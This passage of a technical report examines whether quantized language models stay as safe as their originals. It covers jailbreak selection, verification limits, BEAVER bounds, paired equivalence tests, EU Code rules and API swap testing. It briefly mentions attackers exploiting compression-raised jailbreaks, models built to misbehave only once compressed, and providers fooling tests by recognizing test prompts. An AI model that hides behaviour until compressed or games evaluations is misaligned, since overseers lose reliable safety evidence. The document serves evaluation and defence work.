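Users can select for harmful changes even though rounding does not. Suppose compression randomly changes the harm rate on each jailbreak prompt, typically by a factor of about 1.6 up or down. If the changes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the largest increase among 1,000 prompts will be about fivefold. People share the jailbreaks that work, so the prompts in circulation will tend to be those on which compression happened to raise the rate. An attacker who builds the original model can go further by controlling the effects of the rounding errors.

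The defense is therefore plausible for accidental harms, such as an abusive reply to an ordinary question, and weak for harms that people try to cause. Developers could test it more directly than they do now. Using teacher forcing, they could have both models score harmful replies that neither would write in a million attempts, then check from the ratio q/p whether compression made each one more likely. If the ratios fell evenly above and below 1, that would support the claim that the errors are random for this kind of text. If most were above 1, the copy would have shifted toward harm, even if its average KL was very small.

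## Whether an open-ended set of prompts can be checked

A developer can compute how likely the original and compressed models are to give a rare harmful reply, but only for a prompt that someone has already chosen. Users write their own prompts, so a guarantee for every prompt has to cover text that nobody has written yet.

### How many prompts there are

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, different prompts of 50 tokens. A computer that had tested a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁹ of them. Most of the prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10⁵⁰ sensible prompts. Testing only those would also miss some known jailbreaks, which contain strings that look like nonsense.

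*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that sees only a model's inputs and outputs may have to try every prompt before it can approve the model, because the model could misbehave only on the one prompt left untested. A verifier that reads the weights can do better in principle, because one argument about the arithmetic may cover many prompts at once.

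People who verify image classifiers often certify a small neighborhood around each picture, such as every version in which no pixel changes by more than 1%. Those versions look alike to a person, so they should all get the same label. Text has no natural neighborhood like this, because a small edit such as adding the word "not" can reverse a request. A verifier could certify a small region around the vectors that represent the tokens, but if that region contains no other token's vector, the certificate covers no prompt that a user can type except the original. Agarwal and colleagues make a related objection to Lipschitz bounds, which depend on distances between vectors rather than differences between texts.

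Defining a prompt's neighborhood by the number of changed tokens gives a set of real prompts, but a large one. A 50-token prompt has about 5 million neighbors that differ from it in one token and 12 trillion that differ in two. At 1,000 prompts a second, testing the 5 million would take 83 minutes and testing the 12 trillion would take nearly 400 years.

Exhaustive testing works for small, structured sets. A developer who wants to cover 20 wordings of a request about each of 1,000 dangerous substances has only 20,000 prompts to run. For larger sets, Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with finitely many states, which standard methods can verify. Their conversion covers a one-layer transformer and needs the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens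 and a maximum length of two tokens each, there are about 10²⁰ combinations.

### Impossible in principle and infeasible in practice

Some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case, however long it runs. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether an algorithm could take any transformer and determine whether some input makes it output 1. If 1 stands for harm, a safety claim is the claim that no such input exists. Two models can be compared in the same way if one network computes both and outputs 1 when they disagree.

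Whether any input makes a transformer output 1 is undecidable for a class of transformer encoders, which read a whole input and give one output. The proof builds a transformer for each set of tiles in a tiling puzzle. The transformer reads its input as a list of tiles laid out in rows, and outputs 1 only if the list starts and ends with the right tiles and all neighboring tiles match. No algorithm can determine for every set of tiles whether a valid arrangement exists, so none can determine for every transformer in the class whether some input gives 1.

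This result applies only when inputs can be arbitrarily long and numerical precision can grow with input length, even if the number of bits grows only logarithmically. If either the input length or the number of bits is fixed, the problem is decidable. With a fixed number of bits, the model can distinguish only finitely many situations, so any sufficiently long input that gives 1 can be shortened without changing the output. An algorithm therefore needs to search only up to a certain length, though this limit can be exponential in the size of the model.

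Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that deciding whether two hard-attention transformers accept the same inputs is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, this takes double exponential time in the worst case. In hard attention, each position attends only to the single highest-scoring token, whereas softmax attention averages over many.

| Result | Input length | Precision | Answer |
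|---|---|---|---|
| Sälzer and colleagues: does any input give 1? | Unlimited | Unlimited, or growing with the log of the length | Undecidable |
| Sälzer and colleagues: does any input give 1? | Limited | Any | Decidable; NP-complete or harder |
| Sälzer and colleagues: does any input give 1? | Unlimited | Fixed | Decidable; can take at least exponential time |
| Bergsträßer and colleagues: do two models accept the same inputs? | Unlimited | Fixed, or exact fractions | Decidable; EXPSPACE-complete |

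Checking is difficult because a small transformer can count very high. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with n, but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸. On every shorter input, such a transformer gives the same answer as one that rejects everything, so a tester would never find the difference.

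Sälzer and colleagues' hardness proofs rely on a form of hard attention, and they leave open whether the same holds for softmax. Bergsträßer and colleagues report a 2026 result by Sälzer and others that verification is also undecidable for softmax transformers, again with unbounded precision. Bergsträßer and colleagues' own results for fixed precision assume that the hardware always adds numbers in the same order, which ordinary serving software does not guarantee.

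A real language model has a fixed number format and a limited context window. With a window of 100,000 tokens and a vocabulary of the same size, it can receive roughly 10^500,000 different prompts. Because that number is finite, a program could in principle try every prompt and determine whether two deterministic models ever disagree, but no computer will ever finish the check.

The complexity results describe the worst case over a whole class, as the coNP-completeness result of Teuber and colleagues does for ReLU networks, so a particular pair of models may be easier to compare. Sälzer and colleagues note that undecidability doesn't rule out incomplete methods, which may sometimes return no verdict. Few such methods exist for transformers so far, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) counts only a few works on verifying transformers at all.

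### Bounding the harm on one prompt

Even a single prompt has too many possible responses to list, but a few of them may account for most of the probability. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate guaranteed bounds on how often a model's response to one prompt passes an oracle. The figures below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

BEAVER builds a tree of tokens. The root is the prompt, each branch adds a token, and multiplying the next-token probabilities along a path gives the probability of that partial response. The tips of the tree form the frontier. Some tips are complete responses that the oracle has judged, and the rest are unresolved. At every moment,

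lower bound = total probability of complete responses judged harmless,

upper bound = 1 − total probability of complete responses judged harmful.

The true probability of a harmless response lies between the two bounds, and the gap between them is the total probability of the unresolved responses. BEAVER always takes the most probable unresolved response next. If that response is incomplete, one pass of the model gives the probability of each possible next token. If it is complete, the oracle judges whether it is harmless. BEAVER stops when every unresolved response has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance.

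Suppose that responses stop after two tokens and the tolerance is 0.08:

| Step | Likeliest unresolved tip | Probability | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prompt alone | 1.00 | "Sorry" 0.80, "Sure" 0.12, "Well" 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "Sorry" | 0.80 | "Sorry, no" 0.72, "Sorry, but" 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "Sorry, no" | 0.72 | Judged harmless | 0.72 | 1 |
| 4 | "Sure" | 0.12 | "Sure, mix" 0.11, "Sure, no" 0.01 | 0.72 | 1 |
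| 5 | "Sure, mix" | 0.11 | Judged harmful | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Three passes of the model show that between 72% and 89% of responses are harmless. The unresolved 17% begins with "Well", "Sorry, but" or "Sure, no".

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that expanding the most probable incomplete response first reaches the tolerance in as few passes as any order can. Any method has to expand every incomplete response whose probability exceeds the tolerance. An incomplete response is never more probable than its beginning, so this order expands exactly those responses.

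With a real vocabulary, each expansion would add about 150,000 tips. BEAVER therefore keeps at most 500 tokens per expansion and drops the least likely tips when the frontier grows too large. It adds the discarded probability to the upper bound, as if all of it led to harmless responses, so the bounds remain valid.

They are valid for the probabilities the software computes, but numerical noise can still change a verdict near a threshold. Two identical runs on one model gave different verdicts for 3 to 6 of 300 prompts.

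### How often BEAVER certifies a prompt as safe

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on three tasks, with 300 prompts each. In the privacy task, a response fails if it contains one of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the company's emails. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ program and fails if its response matches any of a list of insecure patterns. In the toxicity task, the model finishes a provocative sentence, and an automatic classifier scores the result. Every prompt also includes instructions meant to make the model fail.

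A prompt counts as safe if at least 90% of the model's responses pass, and as risky if fewer do. A safe prompt can still produce a failure up to one time in ten. If the lower and upper bounds on the pass rate lie on either side of 90%, the prompt remains unclassified.

| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
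| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Across the five models, BEAVER certified 43% of the privacy prompts as safe, but only 14% of the code prompts and 15% of the toxicity prompts, partly because the models failed on many of them. BEAVER also left 46% of the code prompts and 21% of the toxicity prompts undecided, compared with 6% of the privacy prompts.

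A safe verdict is harder to reach than a risky one. BEAVER can call a prompt risky once it finds failures with a total probability of just over 10%, but to call it safe, it has to find complete, passing responses with a total probability of 90%. In the code and toxicity tasks, it can also fail a response as soon as an insecure or toxic passage appears, because nothing written later removes that passage, but it can pass a response only once the response is complete.

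The problem is clearest with refusals. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested two models that reason before answering, and selected the cases where the model had decided in its reasoning to refuse a toxic request. BEAVER certified the answer as safe in 45 of 103 cases for one model and in 1 of 301 for the other. The uncertified cases usually showed no sign of harm, but a model can phrase a refusal in many ways, and each wording was too improbable for BEAVER to resolve.

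Longer responses make this worse. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely words at every step, and the tolerance is 0.001. After ten tokens, each partial response has a probability of 1/1,024, so BEAVER stops. By then it has resolved none of the 32-token responses, so its bounds are still 0 and 1. Even if the most likely token had a probability of 0.98 at every step, the most likely 500-token response would have a probability of only 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or 0.00004.

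Wadhwa and colleagues say that checking a prompt takes more passes as responses get longer, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of length. They capped responses at 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks, which also had different oracles and a stricter tolerance. Checking a prompt took an average of 19 passes for privacy, 538 for toxicity and 1,139 for code.

More computation settles more prompts, up to a point. For Qwen3-4B on code, tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the number of safe verdicts from 24 to 93, but it took 28 times as many passes and still left 99 prompts undecided. Restricting the sampling helps more. At a temperature of 0.7, with limits on which tokens the model could pick, only 9 prompts stayed undecided. Greedy decoding left none undecided, because each prompt has only one response to judge. The verdicts from restricted sampling apply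 only if users run the model with the same settings.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a baseline that samples responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts as risky with less than a quarter of the passes, partly because a repeated sample adds nothing to the baseline's total. An ordinary statistical estimate counts repeated samples too. If 300 randomly sampled responses are all harmless, the rate of harm is below 1% with 95% confidence, no matter how many wordings the model uses. For a long refusal, this is more useful than bounds of 0 and 1, although it has a chance of error.

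BEAVER also can't show that harm is rarer than the probability it leaves unresolved. On toxicity, that unresolved probability averaged 22 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, so the result can't be used to assess harms that occur once in a million responses.

### Comparing two models on one prompt

Wadhwa and colleagues verify one model at a time. Their bounds can be combined into a guarantee about two models, but the combination below is built from their method and is not a published result.

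Run BEAVER on both models with the same prompt, oracle, maximum length and decoding settings. Let L_p and U_p be the bounds on the original's probability of a harmless response, and L_q and U_q those of the copy. The rise in harm then satisfies

L_p − U_q ≤ q(H | x) − p(H | x) ≤ U_p − L_q.

The copy meets a per-prompt limit with margin m if U_p − L_q is at most m, and breaks it if L_p − U_q is greater than m. Otherwise, the bounds are too wide to show whether the copy meets the limit. For example, with bounds of 0.97 and 0.99 for the original and 0.95 and 0.98 for the copy, the rise in harm is between −1 and 4 percentage points. The copy therefore meets the limit if the margin is five points, but these bounds can't settle the result if the margin is two.

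The method's weakness is that the two gaps add up even when the models are nearly the same. Qwen3-4B's average bounds on toxicity were 0.684 and 0.908. If a model and an identical copy both had those bounds on some prompt, the method could only show that harm had changed by at most 22.4 points. Using one shared tree for both models wouldn't help, because nothing limits how differently they continue an unresolved response. A proven limit on that difference would help, but it would have to come from the weights.

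### Guarantees over a prompt distribution

Certifying prompts one at a time requires choosing which prompts to certify. Wadhwa and colleagues define a prompt distribution by randomly pairing ordinary requests with adversarial instructions. They draw 300 prompts, count those that BEAVER certifies as risky, and calculate a confidence interval for the share of such prompts in the whole distribution. For each of the five models, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky.

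This is a guarantee of danger. A guarantee of safety is much weaker because it has to count the open prompts, those certified as neither risky nor safe, as possibly risky. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 54 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B and 142 as safe. The same kind of interval then puts the true risky share between 14% and 58%.

A relational version would apply the two-model comparison to each sampled prompt and count how often the compressed copy fails or the result is inconclusive. The bound would then apply to the share of prompts on which compression may have raised the harm by more than m, but it would not identify those prompts.

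Wadhwa and colleagues' privacy distribution contains 10,000 prompts, built from 50 requests and 200 sets of instructions for each. They report a speed of about 0.4 seconds per prompt when many run at once, so a developer could check all 10,000 in about 67 minutes and would not need a confidence interval. But the result would cover only those prompts.

If users' prompts follow a different distribution from the one tested, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the change. If at most 1% of the tested distribution is risky, and users send no prompt more than three times as often as it appears there, then at most 3% of what they send is risky. An attacker who finds one bad prompt among 10,000 and sends nothing else makes it 10,000 times as common, so the guarantee no longer limits the risk. The guarantee doesn't apply at all to a prompt the attacker writes from outside the distribution. Testing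 more prompts from the same source doesn't help with either problem.

### Estimating behavior too rare to sample

Researchers have tried to estimate the rates of harms that are too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate how likely each test prompt is to produce a given behavior, even when that probability is tiny. They find that the largest probability in a set of prompts grows predictably with the size of the set, which lets them forecast it for sets up to 1,000 times larger. As a simplified example, suppose the largest probability is about one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000 and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continued, a million prompts would include one that produces the behavior 1% of the time.

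*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods on small transformers. The better ones use importance sampling, which tests suspicious prompts more often and then corrects for it. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 mentions a certain chemical, and a tenth of those produce harm, for an overall rate of one in 100,000. A tester draws 1,000 prompts and makes half of them mention the chemical, which is 5,000 times the natural share. About 50 produce harm. Dividing 50 by 5,000 corrects for the oversampling, and dividing by the 1,000 prompts tested gives the overall rate of one in 100,000. Ordinary testing with 1,000 prompts would probably have found no harm.

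Both approaches could show whether compression has made a rare behavior more common, by estimating how often it occurs in each model. Neither provides a certificate, because a forecast fails if larger sets contain a new kind of prompt that breaks the pattern, and importance sampling misses any harm the tester didn't know where to find.

Wadhwa and colleagues also discuss work by Nazeri and colleagues (2026), who search for harmful responses to one prompt and add up their probabilities. The sum is a guaranteed minimum for the rate of harm on that prompt, so it can prove that a model is unsafe on the prompt but never that it is safe.

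A model can also be built to behave well until someone compresses it, so testing the original alone cannot show how the compressed copy behaves.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

Some researchers want guarantees for advanced AI that don't depend on sampling prompts. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose systems with a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification. People can check such a proof without repeating the work of finding it.

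Supporters can fairly say that the size of the prompt space doesn't rule out certification. Mathematicians prove statements about infinitely many numbers without trying each one. The undecidability results also concern a method that must work for every transformer. A developer needs a proof for only one model and can design that model to be easy to verify. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters, since their hardness proof depends on such counters.

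Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification. Wadhwa and colleagues, who build a verifier themselves, concede that harmfulness has no complete formal definition. Their guarantees are relative to an oracle, in this case a toxicity classifier, and don't cover anything it misjudges. When the set of prompts is open-ended, attackers can search for text that the classifier gets wrong. Agarwal and colleagues object to making models easier to verify by limiting their Lipschitz constants. They argue that this prevents the sharply focused attention that gives transformers their abilities, and that the resulting certificates are too weak to justify the loss.

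The objection about specifications is weaker for compression, because a developer can ask for closeness to the original without defining harm. But nobody has a proof method that gives useful limits for a full-size language model. Until someone does, a developer who needs a guarantee for every prompt has to restrict the prompts. A pharmacy kiosk that lets patients choose one of 500 medicines and one of 20 questions has 10,000 possible prompts. With greedy decoding and fixed kernels, the developer can run all of them through both models and read every answer that changed. If the kiosk also lets patients type freely, the guarantee doesn't cover what they type.

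## How large a test must be, and what evidence is offered now

When users can type anything, a developer can test only a sample of prompts. With a small sample, the developer can easily miss a real drop in refusals and may then report that compression made no significant difference.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't equivalence

In the earlier example, the rate of harmful responses rises from 2% to 5%. Suppose a developer gives both models the same 100 prompts, with one response each, and compression only changes responses for the worse. On average, three responses will change. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, uses only the prompts on which the two models differ, and measures whether the changes favor one direction more than coin flips would. Because all the changes here go the same way, significance at the 5% level requires at least six of them: six coin flips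 all match about 3% of the time, and five match about 6% of the time. Only 8% of such 100-prompt tests will produce at least six changes, so the other 92% will show no significant difference.

A developer could therefore get this result by using fewer prompts. An equivalence test instead starts from the assumption that the difference is too large and requires data to show otherwise, so a test that is too small fails to show equivalence. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies this kind of test to compressed models and calculates how many items it needs.

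### The paired equivalence test

The test works like this:

1. Declare a margin m before running anything.
2. Give both models the same n prompts and judge all the responses with the same oracle.
3. Count b, the prompts on which only the copy gave harmful help, and c, those on which only the original did. The measured change is d = (b − c)/n, and the disagreement rate is (b + c)/n.
4. Calculate the standard error, SE = √(((b + c)/n − d²)/n).
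5. Calculate the 90% interval, d ± 1.645 × SE. The copy passes if the whole interval lies between −m and +m.

Statisticians call this TOST, for "two one-sided tests". One test has to reject the possibility that harm rose by m or more, and the other that it fell by m or more, each with a 5% chance of error. Harm can't have both risen and fallen, so the chance of wrongly passing a copy is still at most 5%, which is why the interval is 90% and not 95%.

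Suppose that on 1,000 prompts, b is 30 and c is 20. The measured rise is 1 point, the standard error is 0.71 points, and the interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2. The difference is not significant by McNemar's test, but the copy still fails the equivalence test at a margin of two points. If 4,000 prompts gave the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.4 to 1.6. The difference would then be statistically significant, but the copy would pass because it is worse than the original by less than the margin.

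### The disagreement rate sets the sample size

Singh's planning formula is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √p_d / m)²,

where p_d is the disagreement rate. The 1.645 comes from the 5% chance of error, and the 0.842 from a target power of 80%, power being the chance that a copy with no true difference passes. The disagreement rate appears because each item contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the difference. If the true difference is zero, the variance of that contribution is just the share of items that aren't 0.

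With 12% disagreement and a margin of two points, the formula gives 1,855 items. Halving the margin to one point quadruples this to 7,420. A developer who treated the two runs as separate samples would plan for 7,722 items at the two-point margin, because that calculation leaves out how often the two models get the same items right.

A harder benchmark can need fewer items. By the same formula, GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, needs 749 items and MMLU needs 2,164, because compression typically changes 4.8% of results on GPQA and 14.0% on MMLU.

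The power term needs a correction, however. A copy passes TOST only if it clears both limits. With 1,855 items and no true difference, it has a 20% chance of missing the upper limit and a 20% chance of missing the lower one, so its chance of passing is 60%, not 80%. For 80% power, each of those chances has to be 10%, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282:

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × √0.12 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,570.

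This figure comes from a separate calculation and does not appear in Singh's paper. In the appendix, Singh explains why 1.645 is a one-sided value but doesn't discuss the power term. The published formula is correct for a test with only one limit.

### A one-sided test for refusals

A refusal specification needs only an upper limit on harmful responses, because a decrease is acceptable. A non-inferiority test therefore drops the lower limit. The developer calculates d + 1.645 × SE, and the copy passes if the result is below the margin m. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the result is 2.2 points, so the copy passes with a margin of three points but fails with a margin of two.

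Singh's formula applies here without correction. With 5% disagreement and a margin of one percentage point, the test needs about 3,100 prompts if the copy is exactly as safe as the original. If the copy is actually half a point worse, only half the margin is left, and the test needs four times as many prompts, about 12,400.

The actual disagreement rate on harmful requests may be well above 5%. Kaya's interval of −3.0 to +3.0 points, from 562 requests with a supplied opening, implies a rate of about 19% if it came from a paired calculation like the one above. At that rate, a test with a one-point margin would need nearly 12,000 prompts.

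Sampling causes disagreement even between identical models. If a model gives harmful help in 40% of its responses to a jailbreak, two copies of it will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). Greedy decoding with fixed kernels removes this noise, but the result then covers only greedy decoding. The prompts also need to be independent draws. Responses to ten rewordings of one request tend to change together, so they provide less evidence than responses to ten separate requests.

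A specification with several limits needs even larger tests. If a copy has an 80% chance of meeting each of three limits, and the results are independent, it has a 51% chance of meeting all three. Raising that to 80% requires about 93% power on each test, which raises the number of prompts for each limit from 3,100 to about 4,800.

### Harms too rare to compare

For very rare harms, a margin in percentage points is as useless as a limit on total variation. The developer can instead try to show that the copy's own rate of harmful responses is low. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no harmful responses in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so a developer who sees no harmful responses can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no harmful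 responses.

Even a copy that meets the limit will often fail this test. If its true rate is one in two million, it has a 22% chance of producing no harmful responses in three million trials. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, somebody has to read about 3,000 false alarms. If it misses half of the harmful responses, the bound doubles.

Comparing two rare rates is harder. Suppose both models give harmful help once in a million responses, and the developer wants to show that the copy's rate is less than double the original's. A test with 80% power needs roughly 26 million responses from each model, about 26 of which would be harmful.

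### What published claims report

Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from public records that list results item by item. Each compares a compressed model with its original on one benchmark or part of one. The models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion weights. In the median comparison, 12% of items changed between correct and incorrect, while the median change in accuracy was only 2.2 points. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those some answers had changed between right and wrong.

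Most of these tests were too small to show either that a compressed copy matched the original within two points or that the two differed significantly. This was true of 69% of comparisons for community-made copies of models from around 2023, and 78% for newer copies released by the software company Red Hat. These shares may not apply to compressed models in general, because the records cover only what people chose to publish.

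Singh then audited 17 claims, published in research papers, model cards and software documentation, that a compressed model performs about as well as its original. One turned out not to meet the audit's inclusion rule. None of the remaining 16 declared a margin in advance or released item-by-item results for the tasks its claim was about, though three released such results for other tasks. Five gave too little information to assess the size of the test.

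Ten of the other 11 had tested enough items for a two-point margin, based on disagreement rates that Singh estimated from the public records. The exception was the GPTQ paper by Frantar and colleagues, which used 1,838 items but needed 2,010. It would have passed if its disagreement rate had been slightly lower. The corrected power term would raise its requirement to about 2,780. The other ten would still pass, because each could already have detected a difference of half the margin or less. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and the audit, which mostly found missing information, gives little reason to think they are.

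Singh's disagreement rates come from exam questions, math problems and similar tests, so they apply to accuracy, not safety. The formula works for any yes-or-no verdict, including whether a response gives harmful help. But a developer has to measure the disagreement rate for refusals separately, on the specific original model and its compressed copy. Passing an accuracy test wouldn't show that the copy is still safe, because some compressed copies have kept their quality but lost their refusals.

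### Calibration samples and scoring rules

GPTQ and AWQ both use a small sample of text, called the calibration sample, to decide how to round a model's weights. Singh tested whether the choice of sample affects which method looks better. The experiment paired each of four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, with each of two benchmarks, for eight cases in total. In each case, Singh compressed the model to 4 bits with both methods, using the same five samples for each, all drawn from one collection of web text.

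In five of the eight cases, which method scored higher depended on the sample. The GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B differed by up to 6.4 points on MMLU. Rankings based on the average of all five samples were more stable. Some of the reversals on math problems could be noise, because those tests had only 1,000 items, but the MMLU results are hard to explain as noise because those tests had 14,042. This variation between copies is another reason for a certificate to identify the exact file. Singh didn't measure refusals, which may vary in the same way.

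The scoring rule can matter even more. The software Singh used for the math test has two rules for extracting the final answer from a response. For one uncompressed model, switching rules raised the measured accuracy on the same outputs from 0.232 to 0.566. The stricter rule had rejected answers such as "$18" because of the dollar sign. Judges can differ just as sharply on whether a response is a refusal, as Kaya and the automated judge did.

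### A five-line reporting standard

Singh proposes that anyone who claims a compressed model is equivalent to its original should:

1. declare a margin;
2. run the paired test at that margin;
3. report how many items changed, beside the net difference;
4. state how many items the test used and how many it needed;
5. release the results for each item.

For most developers, the easiest step is to publish the result for each test item. Results for a few thousand items take up only a few megabytes, and outsiders need them to rerun the paired test. Publishing is harder for a safety test because the models' responses may include working instructions for something dangerous. The developer could publish only the verdicts on the original and compressed models' responses to each prompt, which would let anyone check the arithmetic. An auditor could see the full responses and check whether the judge's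 verdicts were correct.

### "Similarly safe or safer" under the EU Code

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model is exempt from some duties, which gives developers a reason to claim equivalence. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission has confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. The page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta, whose Llama models appear in many of the compression studies.

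A developer must make the case separately for each major risk, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Besides the conditions on benchmark scores and known differences, the Code's text, as hosted by the Future of Life Institute, requires that the developer not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The developer must also know enough about the reference model, and is presumed to if it built that model. The assessment must include a safety margin for measurement error and other uncertainty, and the developer must justify its conclusion in a report to the EU's AI Office.

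The developer can skip the independent external evaluation before release and need not give outside evaluators free access to the model afterward. The developer also need not publish a summary of the model's report, and if the model qualifies for every risk identified, need not update that report every six months. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

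A quantized copy could probably qualify. In the Code's comparisons, "model" means a single version, so a developer could compare a 4-bit version with the 16-bit one. The copy would usually meet the benchmark condition, and the developer would know both versions well. The benchmark condition limits change in only one direction, so it resembles a non-inferiority test without a numerical margin. The Code mentions large samples and statistical power as ways to show that an evaluation is sound, so a regulator could reasonably ask for both.

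The developer might also treat the copy as part of the original model, since the Code's usual definition of a model includes its widely used versions. If compression materially changed the model's capabilities or tendencies, the developer would then have to finish a new risk assessment before releasing the copy.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn these rules into company policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it for a hypothetical company. If a model qualifies as similarly safe, the company documents its reasons and runs lighter evaluations to check that the model "remains within established bounds". It runs a full assessment whenever the model's capabilities, tendencies or configuration change materially. Switching a model from 16 bits to 4 arguably changes its configuration, but the company would still have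 to decide whether the change is material. It could use a non-inferiority test on refusals, with a declared margin, to decide.

### Testing a model behind an API

Many people use models through an API, a connection to a company's server that returns only text. A company could save money by serving a quantized copy without telling its customers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) presents a way to test for this by comparing the API's responses with those of a reference copy of the model, using the same prompts and decoding settings.

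The test uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two responses are. It calculates

MMD² = average similarity within the reference responses + average similarity within the API responses − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. To see how large a result chance alone could produce, the tester pools the responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the result. The API fails if its original result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

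A small change in refusals barely affects the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²). Suppose the kernel is 1 if two responses have the same first word and 0 otherwise, and the only first words are "Sorry" and "Sure". If "Sure" rises from 2% to 5% of responses, MMD² is 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018, on a scale from 0 to 2.

*Model Equality Testing* assumes at the start that the two distributions are equal, so a pass means only that the test found no significant difference. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when smaller models were replaced by quantized copies, the test detected the swap less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, which is how often it would flag an identical model by mistake. The test can also raise false alarms, because different serving software can produce noticeably different responses from the same weights.

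A customer who mainly cares about refusals could run the non-inferiority test through the API instead, since the test needs only the text of the responses. The customer would also need the original model's responses for comparison, which is practical if its weights are public. A dishonest company could still pass by recognizing the test prompts and answering them with the original model.
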